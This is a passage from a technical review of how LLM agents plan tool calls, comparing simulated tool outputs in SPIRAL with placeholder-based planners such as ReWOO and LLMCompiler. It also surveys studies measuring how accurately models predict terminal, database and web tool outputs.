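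Across the five models, SPIRAL's lead over one-pass planning on HuggingFace ranged from about 3 points with Phi 4 to 21 with DeepSeek-V2.5. The lead was largest where one-pass planning was weakest, so a current model would probably gain less. These figures include whatever the search and the critic contributed, as well as the simulator's effect.

Zhang and colleagues did not run two experiments that could have isolated the simulator's contribution. One would keep the search and have the planner refer to earlier outputs by placeholder, as TaskBench's references do. The other would replace the simulator with a few lines of ordinary code that return audio_1.wav for any tool that produces audio, image_1.png for any that produces an image, and so on. TaskBench already lists the output type of each HuggingFace tool. If these fixed names worked as well as the simulator's outputs, the tasks would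 need a consistent name for each file but no prediction by a language model.

The comparison with rival planners has a related weakness. Zhang and colleagues gave each rival the tasks that one-pass planning had failed, and added any it solved to the first-pass successes. With Llama 4 on DailyLifeAPIs, the combined score was 61.6% for ReAct, 67.4% for LATS and 83.6% for SPIRAL. But ReAct depends on real tool outputs, which these services can't return, so the result doesn't show how SPIRAL would compare with a ReAct agent that has working tools.

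The reported token use is also hard to reconcile with the method. Zhang and colleagues report that SPIRAL uses fewer tokens than chain-of-thought prompting with three or five sampled plans. But the planner's prompt contains the tool descriptions, and a full search would send them 50 times. Perhaps most searches ended early, or the count left out some of the input.

### Twenty failures

Zhang and colleagues analysed 20 tasks, 3 from DailyLifeAPIs and 17 from HuggingFace, that SPIRAL failed with Llama 3.3. Judging by the success rates they report, these are all the failures from one run on each set. The plan used the wrong tool in 7 cases, had calls in the wrong order or with the wrong dependencies in 6, had a wrong argument in 4, and stopped too early in 3.

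The call to play movie.mp4 instead of example.mp4 is one of the wrong-argument errors, as SPIRAL had chosen the right tool for each of the user's four requests. Zhang and colleagues trace the mistake to the planner's instructions, which require it to copy values from earlier outputs but don't mention values in the user's request. They add that the simulator and the critic, which both missed the mistake, had no access to the correct specification. However, both of their prompts include the user's request, which names example.mp4, so a critic could have caught the error by comparing the two filenames.

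In one audio task, the simulator's outputs hid a problem with the order of the steps. The user wanted to enhance a recording, identify its speakers, transcribe the speech and translate the transcript. SPIRAL planned to transcribe the speech first, then enhance the recording, translate the transcript and identify the speakers. The simulator wrote a plausible output for each individual call, and the critic found each step reasonable.

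The paper leaves out the plan's arguments, which would determine what happened with real tools. If the planner followed its copying rule, the enhancement tool would receive a transcript and presumably return an error, and the translator would receive the name of an audio file. If the planner gave each tool a suitable input, all four calls might run, but the transcript would come from the unenhanced recording and could contain more mistakes. A program could detect that the enhancement tool was being given a transcript without running or simulating any tools, because TaskBench records that speech recognition produces text and that enhancement takes audio. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding such a check to the simulator.

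Some of the tools judged wrong might have worked. For the shopping deals, SPIRAL chose a general search engine instead of the tool for finding news on a topic. A real search could well have found the deals, but there were no tools to run, so the judge could only go by the tool's name.

SPIRAL's clearest early stop came on a request for eight errands, beginning with installing Photoshop. It planned the installation and then called `finish` with the message that the task was complete. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the budget of 50 iterations, which the search spread too thinly over competing first calls. The tree's depth limit may be a simpler cause. Their README gives a default maximum of 8, and the published algorithm doesn't extend a plan beyond the maximum. A correct plan needed nine steps, eight calls followed by `finish`, so if the experiments used the default limit, the search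 could not have completed one with any budget.

### Why an invented filename costs nothing

None of the four categories covers a plan that fails because a simulated output was false, and TaskBench could not have produced such a failure. The scorer, whether a person or a program, has only the request and reference from TaskBench and the plan from the planner. The actual file name that Text-to-Speech would produce is not in any of these texts, so it cannot affect the score.

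Whether a simulated filename matches the real one makes no difference under any of the likely scoring rules. If the judge compares only the tools and their order, the filename is ignored. If it compares arguments with the reference, output.wav fails to match `<node-0>`, but so would speech_0413.wav, even if the tool really used that name. If a language model judges whether the plan would work, either name would be acceptable. The user's own files are also fictional. Shen and colleagues told GPT-4 to name any file in a request "example", with an extension such as .jpg or .wav, and no recording or photograph had to exist.

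The benchmark can detect a value that conflicts with the request, which is why movie.mp4 counted as an error. The colour of the car did not count as an error because the request didn't mention it. The plan that reports a red car would still have passed if example.jpg were a real photograph of a blue one.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesise from SPIRAL's high scores that its simulated outputs are "a strong proxy for real-world execution". The scores can't support that, because a simulator could have got every filename, colour and transcript wrong and scored just as high, provided that each output was the right kind of value and the planner copied it correctly into the next call.

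## Placeholders in place of simulated values

With placeholders, the whole plan for the audio pipeline looks like this:

```
#E1 = Text-to-Speech[example.txt]
#E2 = Audio-to-Audio[#E1]
#E3 = Automatic Speech Recognition[#E2]
#E4 = Translation[#E3, into French]
```

When Text-to-Speech returns speech_0413.wav, a program replaces #E1 with that name, so the planner never has to invent a filename. The planner still needs information about the type and format of each tool's output. If Text-to-Speech returned a sentence such as "Saved as speech_0413.wav", the program would pass the whole sentence to Audio-to-Audio, which would probably fail.

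### ReWOO and LLMCompiler

The #E notation comes from *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a planning system tested mainly with GPT-3.5. The planner writes all the steps in one request. A program then runs the tools and stores each output under its label. In a second request, a model acting as the *solver* reads the steps and outputs and writes the answer.

The saving grows with the length of the plan. In a simplified version of the derivation by Xu and colleagues, let F be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the prompt (instructions, examples and question), and let each tool call add d tokens. An agent that returns to the model after each of n calls sends

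(n + 1)F + d · n(n + 1)/2

tokens of input. ReWOO's two requests need about 2F + nd. For the audio pipeline (F = 2,000, d = 500 and n = 4), ReWOO would need 6,000 tokens instead of 15,000.

ReWOO was more accurate than ReAct on all six public question sets tested, by 0.4 to 7.2 percentage points, and used 64% fewer tokens overall. Xu and colleagues then read 100 failures from each system on HotpotQA and found faulty reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct also ran out of context in 18 cases, sometimes after alternating between two tools that had both failed. ReWOO never ran out of context, but it had more failures in which a search found nothing useful (29, compared with 20 for ReAct), probably because its plan is fixed and it cannot try a second search.

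In another test, every tool returned only "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. Since the tools had supplied no evidence, ReWOO's remaining correct answers must have come from the model's memory. Xu and colleagues count this result as robustness, but an error message would have been more useful to a user who wanted to know what the tools had found.

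*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon et al., 2023), which came out a few months later, presents LLMCompiler, a system that uses the same kind of plan to run calls at the same time. One example asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. The planner writes two searches, $1 and $2, and a calculation that takes both results as arguments. A program that doesn't use a language model works out from these references that the searches don't depend on each other, and starts them together. It keeps the calculation in a queue until it can replace $1 and $2 with the two numbers.

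Kim and colleagues tested LLMCompiler on 113 questions that combined searches with dependent calculations. With GPT-4 Turbo, it was about as accurate as ReAct (89.4% versus 89.1%), took less than half the time, and cost less than a quarter as much. The audio pipeline would gain less because none of its calls can run in parallel.

### Whole plans and single steps in 2026

The obvious objection to both systems is that the planner commits to a plan before it sees any real output. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy by comparing a planner that writes the full plan in advance with one that writes a single call, reads its output and then writes the next. Both planners refer to the output of step i as $i, so the comparison measures the benefit of reading each output, not of the notation.

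The tasks were questions with definite answers. KQA Pro supplied 929 questions, with 27 tools for searching part of Wikidata, a public database of facts. GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ supplied another 1,115, with seven tools for searching a similar database. One of these questions is about which film under an hour long features the actor Taylor Lautner. The last 1,000 tasks each contained one to five HotpotQA questions, with one tool for searching Wikipedia and another for reasoning about the search results.

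Unlike ReWOO, the full-plan planner could recover from errors. If a step failed or returned nothing, the planner received the results so far and wrote new steps from that point, up to eight times. If an empty result was a legitimate answer, it could continue with its original plan. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in per cent, with the full plan first and single steps second. The last column gives the single-step planner's input tokens as a multiple of the full-plan planner's.

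| Tasks | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3 Flash | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 | 2.7 to 4.7 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 | 3.1 to 3.7 |
| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 | 1.3 to 3.5 |
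| HotpotQA sets | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 | 1.4 to 1.9 |

In 15 of the 20 pairs, the two planners were within three points of each other. Longer chains of dependent calls lowered accuracy for both, mostly by similar amounts.

Planning one step at a time had the clearest advantage on the HotpotQA sets, where Qwen3 gained nearly ten points and GPT-4.1-mini gained three. A likely reason is that a Wikipedia search can return a plausible wrong answer. The single-step planner reads that answer before planning the next step, while the full-plan planner replans only after an error or an empty result. The two other models, which reason at length before they answer, did slightly better with full plans even on these sets.

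The full plan's advantage was largest with Gemini, at 15 points on GrailQA and 17 on GraphQ. Otani and colleagues attribute this to less repetition. With single steps, Gemini made the same call with the same arguments at least twice in 29% of GrailQA tasks and 36% of GraphQ tasks, compared with 2% and zero with full plans. They suggest that having to write out the rest of the plan leads the model to rethink its approach. The prompts may also have contributed, because the replanning prompt forbids repeating a step and the published single-step prompt doesn't.

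Otani and colleagues also made the tools stricter. The database tools stopped accepting near matches for names, and the Wikipedia tool read only the top search result. Most scores fell by similar amounts for both planners. But Gemini's single-step score on the HotpotQA sets fell by 19 points, while its full-plan score fell by 6.5. GPT-5-mini's full-plan score fell by 7 points, and its single-step score rose slightly.

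The single-step planner uses more input tokens because it sends the tool definitions again with every request, so the gap is widest on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools. Full plans usually used more output tokens. Only GPT-5-mini used fewer, although Otani and colleagues say Gemini did too. In the least favourable case, Qwen3 on the HotpotQA sets, the full plan saved about nine input tokens for each extra output token, so it would be cheaper unless an output token cost more than about nine times as much as an input token. The cost difference would be smaller on a service that charges less for text it has already processed.

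*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for whole plans. All 12 models tested were correct less often when they wrote a complete plan than when they received a partial record of calls and outputs and wrote the next one to three calls. GPT-5 scored 74.5% on whole plans and 77.4% on next steps, and the older GPT-4o scored 19.5% and 57.6%. Depending on the model, 3% to 33% of whole plans contained invented facts or invented intermediate results. When the prompt included real outputs, no model invented such content in more than 3% of its responses.

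Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from whether the models could recover from mistakes. The models that Sun and colleagues tested had one attempt at a whole plan, without running any tools that could reveal a mistake. A whole plan also has more places to go wrong than a single next call. For well-defined questions, a planner that can replan after an error seems to lose little by working with placeholders, but Otani and colleagues expect planning one step at a time to remain better for exploratory tasks.

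### How well models connect the steps

A plan with placeholders can still refer to the wrong step. Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026), in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, tested this on questions that managers might ask about customer-service calls. Of the three tools in their plans, one queries a database, one searches call transcripts, and one has a language model combine or reformat results. Each step lists the steps it depends on and refers to their outputs by number, so a database query that starts with (3) covers only the calls that step 3 identified.

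In one study, 14 models wrote plans for 500 questions, and a language model scored the plans against a reference plan on seven measures. The models did best on dependencies, averaging 93% of the available marks, compared with 69% for matching the right tool to each instruction. Even the smallest model, with one billion parameters, earned 71% for dependencies. The dependency average is somewhat inflated because 88 of the questions needed no dependent steps. Still, tracking numbered references doesn't seem to be what makes these plans hard to write.

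Correct references are also not enough to make a plan useful. In a smaller test on 200 questions, Nathan and colleagues ran the plans and had a model judge the final answers. The win rate was 59% for plans written by people, 43% for a system with no plan, and 33% for plans written by models.

### When a placeholder is enough

A placeholder is enough for a handle, such as the audio filename, and for content that only the next tool has to read, such as the transcript in the translation call. But if the user wants to know more about a person the speaker mentions, the planner has to read the transcript to find the name to search for. Wikipedia[#E3] would search for the entire transcript.

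ReWOO works around this by treating a language model as one of the tools. The plan can include a step such as #E4 = LLM[Name the person mentioned in #E3], followed by a search for #E4. The planner still writes the whole plan in advance, and the model reads the real text when the step runs. This requires an extra request, and any error in the reading step is passed to the next call.

An example in the paper by Xu and colleagues has such an error. The question is who created the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Polito. ReWOO's plan looks up Polito, has a language model name the comic, looks up the film, and has the model name the comic's creator. The model picked *The Rocketeer* from a list of Polito's films, and the final answer was Dave Stevens. But according to the Wikipedia article fetched next, Stevens sold the film rights in 1983, so the comic can't date from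 1989. *The Crow*, which is also on the list, fits the question better. No step in the plan compared the dates. A ReAct agent, which reads each output before making the next call, saw the same article and still gave the same answer.

A reading step can't help when the number of steps in the plan depends on what it reads. Xu and colleagues give the example of a household simulation in which an agent must put a vase in a safe. The planner doesn't know which of the room's drawers, shelves and cabinets holds a vase, so it would have to write steps for searching every one, whereas an agent that looks as it goes can stop at the first vase.

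### A plan that depends on the weather

For the choice between an outdoor table and cinema tickets, the planner can write both bookings and let the real forecast decide between them:

```
#E1 = Forecast[Saturday evening]
#E2 = LLM[Answer "dry" or "wet", given #E1]
if #E2 is "dry":  Book-Table[outdoors]
otherwise:        Buy-Tickets[cinema]
```

The second step is needed because a real forecast might be a 40% chance of showers, which a program can't match to either branch without a rule. This plan is complete and contains no guess about the weather. But each independent yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible paths, so ten conditions give 1,024.

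Alternatively, the agent can pause to get the forecast and then plan the rest. Based on the token figures from the audio example, this adds a request of about 2,500 tokens. Kim and colleagues recommend fixed branches for simple conditions and a new plan for complex ones. They tested replanning on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Their planner wrote one round of proposals and evaluations at a time and used the best results to plan the next. With GPT-4, this solved 75% of the games in an average of 84 seconds, while an existing method that worked through the options in sequence solved 74% in 241 seconds.

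The agent needs a way to determine when to pause. Otani and colleagues' replanning rule would not be enough here, because it triggers only on errors and empty results. A forecast of rain is a valid output, so a plan with only the outdoor booking would go ahead.

In the weather task that Zhang and colleagues use to introduce SPIRAL, a standard agent follows a fixed plan that breaks the user's condition, while SPIRAL takes account of the weather before it acts. Its search can show that the forecast should come first and the booking should match it. But the forecast in its plan is simulated, so the finished plan may still book an outdoor table on a wet evening.

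Simulating two forecasts, one dry and one wet, and drafting a branch for each would be safer than simulating only one. Neither forecast would have to be true, because the choice of branch would depend on the real one.

### What a concrete value can add

A placeholder looks the same whatever it stands for. If a plan mistakenly sends a transcript to the audio enhancement tool, the call reads Audio-to-Audio[#E1], just as it would for a recording. With a simulated transcript, the call would read Audio-to-Audio["Good morning, everyone"], and a model or person checking the plan would be more likely to notice the mistake.

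Concrete values can also show that a step does nothing. One of ReWOO's plans calculates how many wings are on the birds that someone can buy with $200, at $20 each. The second step divides the money by 20 and multiplies the result by 20. In symbols this looks like a calculation of the total cost, but with numbers it is clear that the step starts with 200 and returns 200.

Nathan and colleagues found both a type mismatch and a missing step without running any tools or making up their outputs. They had a language model inspect each step of a draft plan and revise it, and kept the successive versions, which they call the plan's *lineage*. One question was about unresolved calls in which the customer's mood had improved. The first version tried to find these calls with a single database query, although the database doesn't record changes of mood within a call. The second searched the transcripts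 for the change, but passed the resulting table to a database tool that accepts only call identifiers. The third added a step to extract the identifiers, and the fourth added a step to compare the results. The model could find the faults because the tool descriptions specified what each tool accepts and returns.

Across the 500 test questions, this procedure raised the share of plans in the top two of seven quality grades from 14% to 23%. Showing models examples of lineages when they wrote new plans had no clear benefit. By the same measure, six of the 14 models did better with the examples, five did worse and three stayed the same.

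A simulated value is most likely to help when a tool's description doesn't specify the form of its output. Even then, it may only repeat the planner's assumption. Xu and colleagues describe plans that look up a person on Wikipedia and then extract the person's age from the article, which fails if the article doesn't give it. A model that wrote such a plan would probably include an age in a simulated article too, so the plan would look sound.

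None of these studies directly compares placeholders with simulated values. Xu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues compare placeholders with step-by-step use of real outputs, and Otani and colleagues use placeholders in both of their planners. Zhang and colleagues compare SPIRAL with seven other approaches, none of which plans with placeholders. A fair comparison would run plans with placeholders and plans with simulated values on working tools, where a false filename or forecast could make a plan fail.

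## Which tool outputs a model can predict

Once a tool has run, its real output shows whether a simulated one was right. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that speeds up agents that type commands into a terminal. While a command runs, a small model predicts what it will print, and the agent's main model starts on the next step from that prediction. When the real output arrives, AOSpec applies the strictest form of the test, keeping the early work only if the prediction matches byte for byte.

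### Exact matches in a terminal

In one configuration, the small model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, predicted outputs for the agent program mini-swe-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. With one guess per command, it was right 2.4% of the time before fine-tuning (further training on recorded commands and their real outputs) and 29.1% after. With five guesses, its accuracy rose from 28.1% to 32.9%. The model could evidently produce many of the right outputs before fine-tuning but seldom put them first, so fine-tuning mostly improved its first guess.

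AOSpec can use five guesses because it later gets the real output and can keep the guess that matches. A planner like SPIRAL, which runs no tools, cannot check which guess is right, so the one-guess figures are the relevant ones.

A byte-for-byte match is stricter than most plans need. A prediction with the right content but the wrong process identifier counts as a failure, and Chen and colleagues suggest ignoring differences of that kind. The advantage of an exact match is that the result doesn't depend on how lenient a judge is.

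Correct predictions also differ in how much time they save. In the runs that Chen and colleagues recorded, the 17% of commands that took a second or longer accounted for 97% of tool time. A model that predicted only the other 83% would have an impressive success rate and save at most 3% of the waiting. AOSpec therefore gives each candidate output c the score

V(c) = p(c | history, call) × T̂(c)

where p is the probability that the small model assigns to c, and T̂ is the usual running time of commands with similar outputs. Ranking by this score saved 60.5 seconds of waiting per task, compared with 47.6 when AOSpec ranked by probability alone. Across nine configurations, the full system shortened replayed runs by 11.8% to 32.5%, with the largest savings when the main model wrote fastest. Part of the saving came from a second technique, in which AOSpec predicts a future command and runs it early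 in an isolated copy of the environment.

### Outputs that follow from the context

AOSpec needs that second technique because a model cannot predict some outputs. Chen and colleagues contrast a file comparison with the metrics from training a machine-learning model. If an agent has already read two files, a model can work out whether they differ. But nothing in the context determines how accurate a newly trained classifier will be, so the agent has to run the training. Such outputs are *environment-dependent*, meaning that they depend on facts the model cannot see, such as which files exist, which processes are running or what a database holds.

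The same tool can produce both predictable and environment-dependent outputs. The first time an agent lists the files in a folder, the output is environment-dependent. If the agent then deletes one file and lists the folder again, the second output follows from the first, unless another program has changed the folder in the meantime.

A model can sometimes predict a tool's output by reasoning from the context. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to simulate the environments that agents work in. In one test, the simulator had seen the text of a file several steps earlier and had to predict the output of a command that counts the file's bytes. It counted the text character by character, including the line breaks, and got the correct total of 53. In another test, a command requested data from a local web server and passed the response to a program that reads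 JSON, a structured text format. The machine lacked software that the server needed. The simulator reasoned that the server had never started, so the request would return nothing and the JSON program would stop with a particular error.

Other outputs are determined by the call but take too much calculation to predict. A program that starts its random number generator from the seed 42 prints the same numbers every time. The simulator identified these numbers as ones it couldn't compute and predicted only the format of the output.

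Models also get some outputs wrong even when the context determines them. Zuo and colleagues checked outputs that depended on an earlier step, such as the contents of a file that the agent had written and later read back. The best model passed 88% of these checks for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but no model passed more than 56% for terminal commands. Errors were easier to predict. When a missing file or an invalid argument made failure certain, GPT-5.4 produced a suitable error for 85% of MCP tool calls and 89% of terminal commands. SPIRAL's simulator would have trouble predicting these errors because it doesn't see the earlier steps.

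Removing all the earlier steps from the prompt of AOSpec's small model reduced its accuracy only slightly, from 33.3% with the full context to 29.9%. Most of its correct predictions evidently needed little more than the command itself, perhaps because many commands print nothing or a standard message when they succeed.

### Form and fact

Zuo and colleagues also built a benchmark of 2,170 real outputs from seven kinds of environment. Four are text environments: tools that use the Model Context Protocol, web search, terminals and software engineering. The other three are graphical interfaces, which the benchmark represents as text. A language model, GPT-5.2, compares each simulated output with the real one and gives it a score from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions:

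- format, meaning whether the output has the right structure;
- factuality, meaning whether its facts are correct;
- consistency, both within the output and with earlier steps;
- realism, meaning whether it behaves like the real environment in its style, responses and range of values;
- quality, meaning whether it is complete without being too long.

The benchmark converts the average to a scale of 0 to 100. The larger of the two Qwen-AgentWorld models had the highest overall score, 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. In the text environments, the best scores were 70.1 for the protocol's tools, 68.5 for software engineering, 59.2 for terminals and 37.8 for search. Search is hard because the simulator has to supply the contents of web pages, which change all the time.

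Zuo and colleagues tried three different language models as judges, and all three ranked format and consistency as the strongest dimensions and factuality as the weakest. The separate scores they report come from the reinforcement learning of their smaller model. Over 440 training steps, its consistency rose from 2.81 to 3.10 out of 5, and its factuality from 2.03 to 2.26. Format achieved 90% of its improvement in the first 90 steps, while consistency took about 250. A simulated output can therefore be well formatted and consistent but still contain wrong facts.

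Even the factuality scores can overstate how useful a simulated output is to a planner. The judge requires an exact match only for content that a simulator could have worked out, such as the result of a calculation. It accepts a plausible guess for files that existed before the agent started, and any valid number for a process identifier, such as 42731 when the real one is 18204. The judge's instructions for the protocol's tools treat generated identifiers and file paths the same way. As on TaskBench, a plausible but wrong filename therefore doesn't lower the score, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that the next call would work 70% of the time.

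A simulated search for the film *Big Eyes* shows the difference. After 100 training steps, the simulator produced a link to the film database IMDb with the made-up identifier tt2333444. After 200 steps, the identifier was tt2988794, the sources came in a more natural order, and the descriptions were closer to the real ones. Zuo and colleagues present this as a gain in realism, but the second identifier is also wrong, so an agent could not use it to open the film's page.

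### Invented rules and wrong records

Hidden information can't explain most of the errors in *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven models all the stored data of a small software system, a tool call, and the tool's source code. The models had to predict both the output and every change the call would make to the data. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the result of running the code. The 400 calls came from 167 systems, including one for managing investments and one for checking login codes.

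The table gives the percentage of exact matches. GLM-5 had the most accurate outputs overall.

| Calls | Number | Output, GLM-5 | Data, GLM-5 | Data, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes, including failed calls | 100 | 77 | 100 | 99 to 100 |
| 1 or 2 changes | 50 | 94 | 44 | 22 to 50 |
| 3 to 6 changes | 200 | 81.5 | 14 | 8.5 to 17.5 |
| 7 to 12 changes | 50 | 70 | 28 | 4 to 28 |

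Overall, the models predicted the data correctly in 32.5% to 42.3% of cases, while a program that always predicted no change would score 25%. On the 300 calls that did change something, the models were right only 10% to 23% of the time. When Liu and colleagues let the models reason before answering, the best overall score rose only to 43.5%.

A correct output often hid an error in the data. For four of the models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, between 50% and 64% of the failures on calls with three or more changes came with a perfectly correct output. In a simulated plan, such an error would stay out of sight until a later call read the record that the simulator had failed to update. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 had much lower output scores, largely because they gave the message without the structured wrapper that the code puts around it.)

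In one case, the real tool accepted a call to add three wildlife observations to a database. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the tool would reject the observations as duplicates made within one minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 predicted that it would reject them for invalid latitudes, although one of the latitudes was 38.75, roughly that of Lisbon. The source code in the prompt contained neither rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 correctly predicted that the tool would add three records, but they put wrong values in the records. Claude made up the observers' identifiers and the times, though the call had supplied both.

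Another call marked a task as completed. The data in the prompt listed the task as in progress, and the real tool accepted the change. DeepSeek predicted that the tool would return an error because the task was already complete, Gemini because another task had to come first, and MiniMax because the task didn't exist. Real task managers have rules like these, so the models were probably relying on what such software usually does instead of the code they were given.

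A planner could abandon a call that would have worked if the model wrongly predicts a rejection. If the model instead predicts a record with the wrong values, the plan continues, and a later call might send a question to the wrong observer.

### How errors accumulate

If a plan needs n simulated values, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the probability that all are right is pⁿ. For five values at 90% each, this is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The audio pipeline needs three values (two filenames and a transcript) before it can make its last call. If each had a 33% chance of being right, about the best that AOSpec's small model achieved on terminal outputs, the chance of getting all three right would be 0.33³ ≈ 0.04. For a 90% chance of getting five values right, each would need to be about 98% reliable.

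Real predictions aren't independent, so the exact formula is

P(all n right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability that a value is right *given that all the earlier ones were*. Two sets of results show how far this can be from pⁿ. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model correctly predicted an agent's next call, its next three calls and its next five. Liu and colleagues tested predictions of stored data on a larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes. The table compares the results, in per cent, with what independence would imply.

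| What had to be right | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| The next call | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| The next 3 calls | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| The next 5 calls | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 data change, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 | 81 |
| 2 data changes | 39 | 66 |
| 5 data changes | 5 | 35 |
| 7 data changes | 24 | 23 |

Accuracy fell steeply as the chains of calls got longer, but a five-call prediction was still about 30 times as likely to be right as it would be if success on each call were independent. About half of the chains that were right for three calls were also right for five, or roughly 71% for each extra call. A model that has correctly predicted three calls in a row is probably in a routine part of the task, where the next calls are also easy to predict.

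An average hides this variation. If a model is right 90% of the time on half of all tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, its average is 50%. If every prediction independently had a 50% chance of being right, the model would have a 3% chance of making five correct predictions in a row on a task. Its actual chance is 30%, nearly all of it from the easy tasks. Chen and colleagues measured predicted calls, not predicted outputs, but easy outputs probably cluster in certain tasks too.

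The results for data changes mostly show the opposite trend. Gemini was right on 81% of calls with one change and only 5% of calls with five. A call that makes several changes often also creates a log entry or records the time, which is harder to predict than the main change. Accuracy recovers at seven changes for a different reason. In the original benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that the large updates models got right were mostly repetitive, such as blocking a run of consecutive dates in a booking calendar. Once a model has the pattern, it gets every date right, so accuracy depends more on how many separate things the model has to work out than on how many values change.

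Errors also spread when a simulator builds on its own predictions. Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, give a bound on how much reward an agent can lose by planning with an imperfect simulator:

loss ≲ 2ε / (1 − γ) + ε_plan + C δ / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the simulator's error on a single step, ε measures how much important detail the agent's description of its situation leaves out, ε_plan is the loss from imperfect planning, and C is a constant. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter. If γ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, this horizon doubles from 5 to 10 steps and the term with δ quadruples. That term grows with the square of the horizon because a longer plan has more steps at which an error can occur and more steps for each error to affect. Holt and colleagues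 use the bound only to motivate their design and don't estimate its terms.

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) varied how many steps ahead an agent simulated before each action on a computer. Simulating two steps worked best when the simulator had only the model's own knowledge, and looking further ahead lowered the agent's success rate. When the simulator could consult tutorials, three steps worked best.

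### What raises accuracy

The tutorials help because they describe how a particular program behaves. R-WoM, short for retrieval-augmented world model, rewrites the user's goal as a search query, finds tutorial passages with a similar meaning, and has a language model rank them by relevance. It then adds the highest-ranked passages to the simulator's prompt. In one of Mei and colleagues' examples, an agent has to insert a screenshot into a document at the cursor. The agent loses the cursor's position and gets stuck without a tutorial, but uses the program's Insert Image command when it has one.

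The models that Mei and colleagues tested were already fairly good at single steps. Given two possible next states of a web page, they picked the real one 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is much easier than writing the next state from nothing. When the models had to write a whole procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans agreed with the correct one. With retrieved tutorials, 85% to 95% did. That gain is partly due to the test's design, because the correct procedures also came from tutorials, and the test had only 40 tasks. Still, the agents completed more tasks in working software when their simulator had the tutorials.

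Documentation could help a simulator with the audio pipeline if the tool names its files by a rule. Suppose that, according to the manual, Text-to-Speech names its files speech_ followed by the month and day. A simulator with the manual could then correctly predict speech_0413.wav on 13 April. If the documented name is a random string instead, the simulator could predict only the name's format.

When there is no manual, an agent can learn from its own attempts. Holt and colleagues built a planner that plays text games, including one where the player must cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. After each game, a language model looks for short facts that would have helped, such as the position of a hole. The system then replays the game and has the simulator predict each step with the new fact in its prompt. It keeps the fact only if the predictions improve. In later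 games, the facts help the planner propose moves, simulate them and judge the resulting positions. The planner earned higher total rewards than ReAct or search without the facts.

The check is fairly weak, because it tests a fact on the same game it came from. Holt and colleagues therefore also drop any fact that the next game contradicts. Some facts about tools would stay true longer than others. For example, a service that returns a full sentence with the filename inside it will probably still do so tomorrow, but a folder that contains output.wav today might not contain it then.

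An even simpler kind of memory stores past outputs and reuses them when an agent repeats a call. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, this method worked well in configurations where the same outputs kept recurring, but saved little time elsewhere. A predictor can also keep its memory between tasks and record which calls usually follow one another, so its accuracy can improve with use if agents do similar work every day. However, a stored output can go out of date, as a list of files does when an agent deletes one.

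Training a model on real outputs builds some of this knowledge into the model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples from systems outside their benchmark. Its accuracy on stored data rose from 29.5% to 45.3%, higher than that of any of the seven much larger models. Most of its advantage was on calls with up to four changes. It was right on only 2% of calls with exactly five changes, so training had not taught it to follow the more complicated code reliably.

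### What no added knowledge can supply

Some values don't exist until the call runs. The simulated business card in the training example from Crouse and colleagues had an identifier beginning card_9f4b2c6e. If a real service picks those eight characters at random from the digits and the letters a to f, there are 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. Reading the format in a manual or remembering the identifiers of earlier cards wouldn't help a model guess which combination the service picked.

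Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was the only model to correctly predict all four changes to existing records when a call checked an item back in to an equipment-lending system. GPT-5.4 also predicted the new log entry, but it had to make up the entry's key because the tool generated the key when it ran. Models have similar trouble predicting times. Another call checked a login code and recorded the time, which no model predicted correctly. Qwen3.5 came within 34 seconds, which is still wrong under an exact comparison.

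Only 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, depending on the model, involved a time or a generated value. In the rest, the prompt contained everything the model needed to get the answer right.

When a simulator lacks a fact about the environment, another tool can usually provide it. For example, an agent can list a folder to check whether output.wav already exists, and a simulator with that list in its prompt can avoid the name if it is taken. But listing the folder is a real tool call, so the agent has to wait for at least one real output before it can predict the others.

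A planner can use a placeholder for a random identifier instead of guessing it. But it must wait for a newly trained classifier's real accuracy before deciding whether to deploy the classifier or retrain it.

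## Executing plans that were built on simulated outputs

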